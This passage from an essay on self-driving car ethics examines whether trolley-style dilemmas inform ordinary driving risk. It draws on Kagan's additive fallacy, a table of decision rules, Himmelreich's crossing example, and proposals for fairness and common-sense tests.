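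But the dilemma hardly narrows down k. A person with a k of 20 and a person with a k of 100 would agree on whether to swerve when death is certain and when its chance is 1%, but at a 10% chance the first would swerve and the second would not.

Some moral questions also disappear when every outcome is certain. Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to kill one person and another gives each of five people a 20% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but many people would think it fairer to spread the risk. Nyholm and Smids also ask why it might be wrong to expose someone to a danger that never materialises. Neither question arises in a trolley case, so Keeling's claim that the same properties matter with and without risk seems too strong.

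### Does a factor always carry the same weight?

The calculation with k also assumes that causing a death carries the same extra weight at every level of risk. Kagan (1988) argues in *The additive fallacy* that a morally relevant factor need not carry the same weight in every case.

Kagan criticized a common way of arguing from pairs of examples. In a famous pair by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets the child die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

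According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan objected that this conclusion treats the morality of an act as a sum, in which each factor adds or subtracts its own amount. Without that assumption, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases could still make a difference in another. In other pairs, the killing seems far worse. Kagan saw no reason why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply.

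If the rider in the motorcyclist case were deliberately riding at the crowd instead of skidding, many people would then allow the car to ram the motorcycle, although it would still be killing one person to save the others. Whether the motorcyclist is an attacker affects how much the difference between killing and letting die matters.

Probability could affect it too. In a mild version of the truck case, which drivers meet every day, an oncoming truck is running close to the centre line. The self-driving car can remove a small risk to its passengers by moving slightly towards the kerb, but this gives a cyclist a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. The table compares four rules, assuming five pedestrians in the motorcyclist case. "Passengers' risk" is the expected number of passenger deaths per million such encounters if the car stays where it is.

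| Rule for deaths the car causes | Motorcyclist | Passengers' risk is 5 | Passengers' risk is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them like any other death | ram | move over | move over |
| Count them ten times | brake | **stay** | move over |
| Count them ten times only if death is nearly certain | brake | move over | move over |
| Add a fixed penalty of ten deaths for putting anyone at risk | brake | **stay** | **stay** |

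The second rule is what Keeling's method gives if a death that the car causes is ten times as bad as one it doesn't cause. The last rule is absurd in traffic, because it would almost always forbid the car to move over, even when the risk to anyone else was slight. Yet in the motorcyclist case, it tells the car to brake, as do the two rules above it. A committee could therefore agree unanimously that the car should brake in that case and still not know how it should treat the cyclist.

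The first rule fails in the dilemma, but on this road it leads to the same choices as the third. A rule's failure in a dilemma doesn't show that it works badly for small risks, just as a consistent car's failure at the extreme shows nothing about easier cases. An engineer who knows that "minimise harm" is false as a general principle might still use it to choose a position in the lane.

Kagan's argument doesn't undermine Keeling's refutation, because a single case in which something else matters is enough to show that harm is not the only thing that matters. But it does mean that we can't infer how much the difference between killing and letting die matters in ordinary driving from the fact that it matters in a dilemma. Keeling thinks we should expect the moral relations in dilemmas to carry over to ordinary driving unless we have good reason to believe that they are radically different.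 This is a reasonable basis for concluding that a factor matters at all, but not for deciding how much weight to give it, and a car can't be programmed to divide risks between its passengers and a cyclist without that weight.

Less may also carry over than the truck example suggests. The truck was an outside danger, whereas in most ordinary driving the car itself is the danger to everyone near it. If it passes a cyclist too closely in order to leave more room for a pedestrian, it would be causing any harm to either of them rather than allowing it, so the difference between killing and letting die gives no guidance.

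### Priorities at a crossing

Himmelreich thinks everyday situations raise harder questions than moral dilemmas do. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, Himmelreich describes joining a group of engineers at Stanford and expecting to discuss whose life a car should save, but the group spent its meetings on how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing.

Deciding that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a pedestrian doesn't settle how much it should slow down at a crossing where a parked van hides the kerb. Human drivers judge this by feel, but an engineer has to make a decision that applies to every car running the software. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that slowing down delays the car's only occupant by 2 seconds and reduces the chance of killing a pedestrian by one in a billion. Over a billion approaches, slowing down would save one life on average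 and add 63 years of travelling time.

The benefits and risks can also fall on different people. Himmelreich cites research in Portland, Oregon, in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white pedestrians before they could cross, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network trained on human driving could learn the same habit. In the US, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's family has lost, so a manufacturer that wants to limit its costs has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas.

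De Freitas and Anthony, with different colleagues, have proposed tests that suit these problems better. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* points out that when people pass a driving test, we presume they have enough common sense to behave ethically in situations the test didn't cover. It argues that self-driving cars probably shouldn't get the same benefit of the doubt. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, the paper asks for driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" here means treating situations that seem alike the same way.

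*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) bases its rules on US law. A car must first keep its duty of care to every road user, then actively avoid harm, and then follow the traffic code. These rules would presumably forbid ramming the skidding motorcyclist, to whom the car also owes a duty of care, so they pass the test that "minimise harm" fails. But words such as "reasonable" still have to become numbers before a car can pass or fail, and D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that developers must turn a "reasonable and prudent" following distance into a figure.

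It is easier to test whether a car treats people alike. Li and colleagues rotated whole scenes on the map to see whether the cars under test changed their behaviour, and an engineer could do something similar at a crossing. The engineer would keep the pedestrian's position, speed and view of the road the same while changing the person's skin colour, age or clothing, or the apparent wealth of the street. A car that stops less often for some people than for others fails, and nobody has to solve a trolley case to see why. A car that passes may still drive too fast past everyone, and the people who share the road with it have to decide how much delay they will accept to make the crossing safer.
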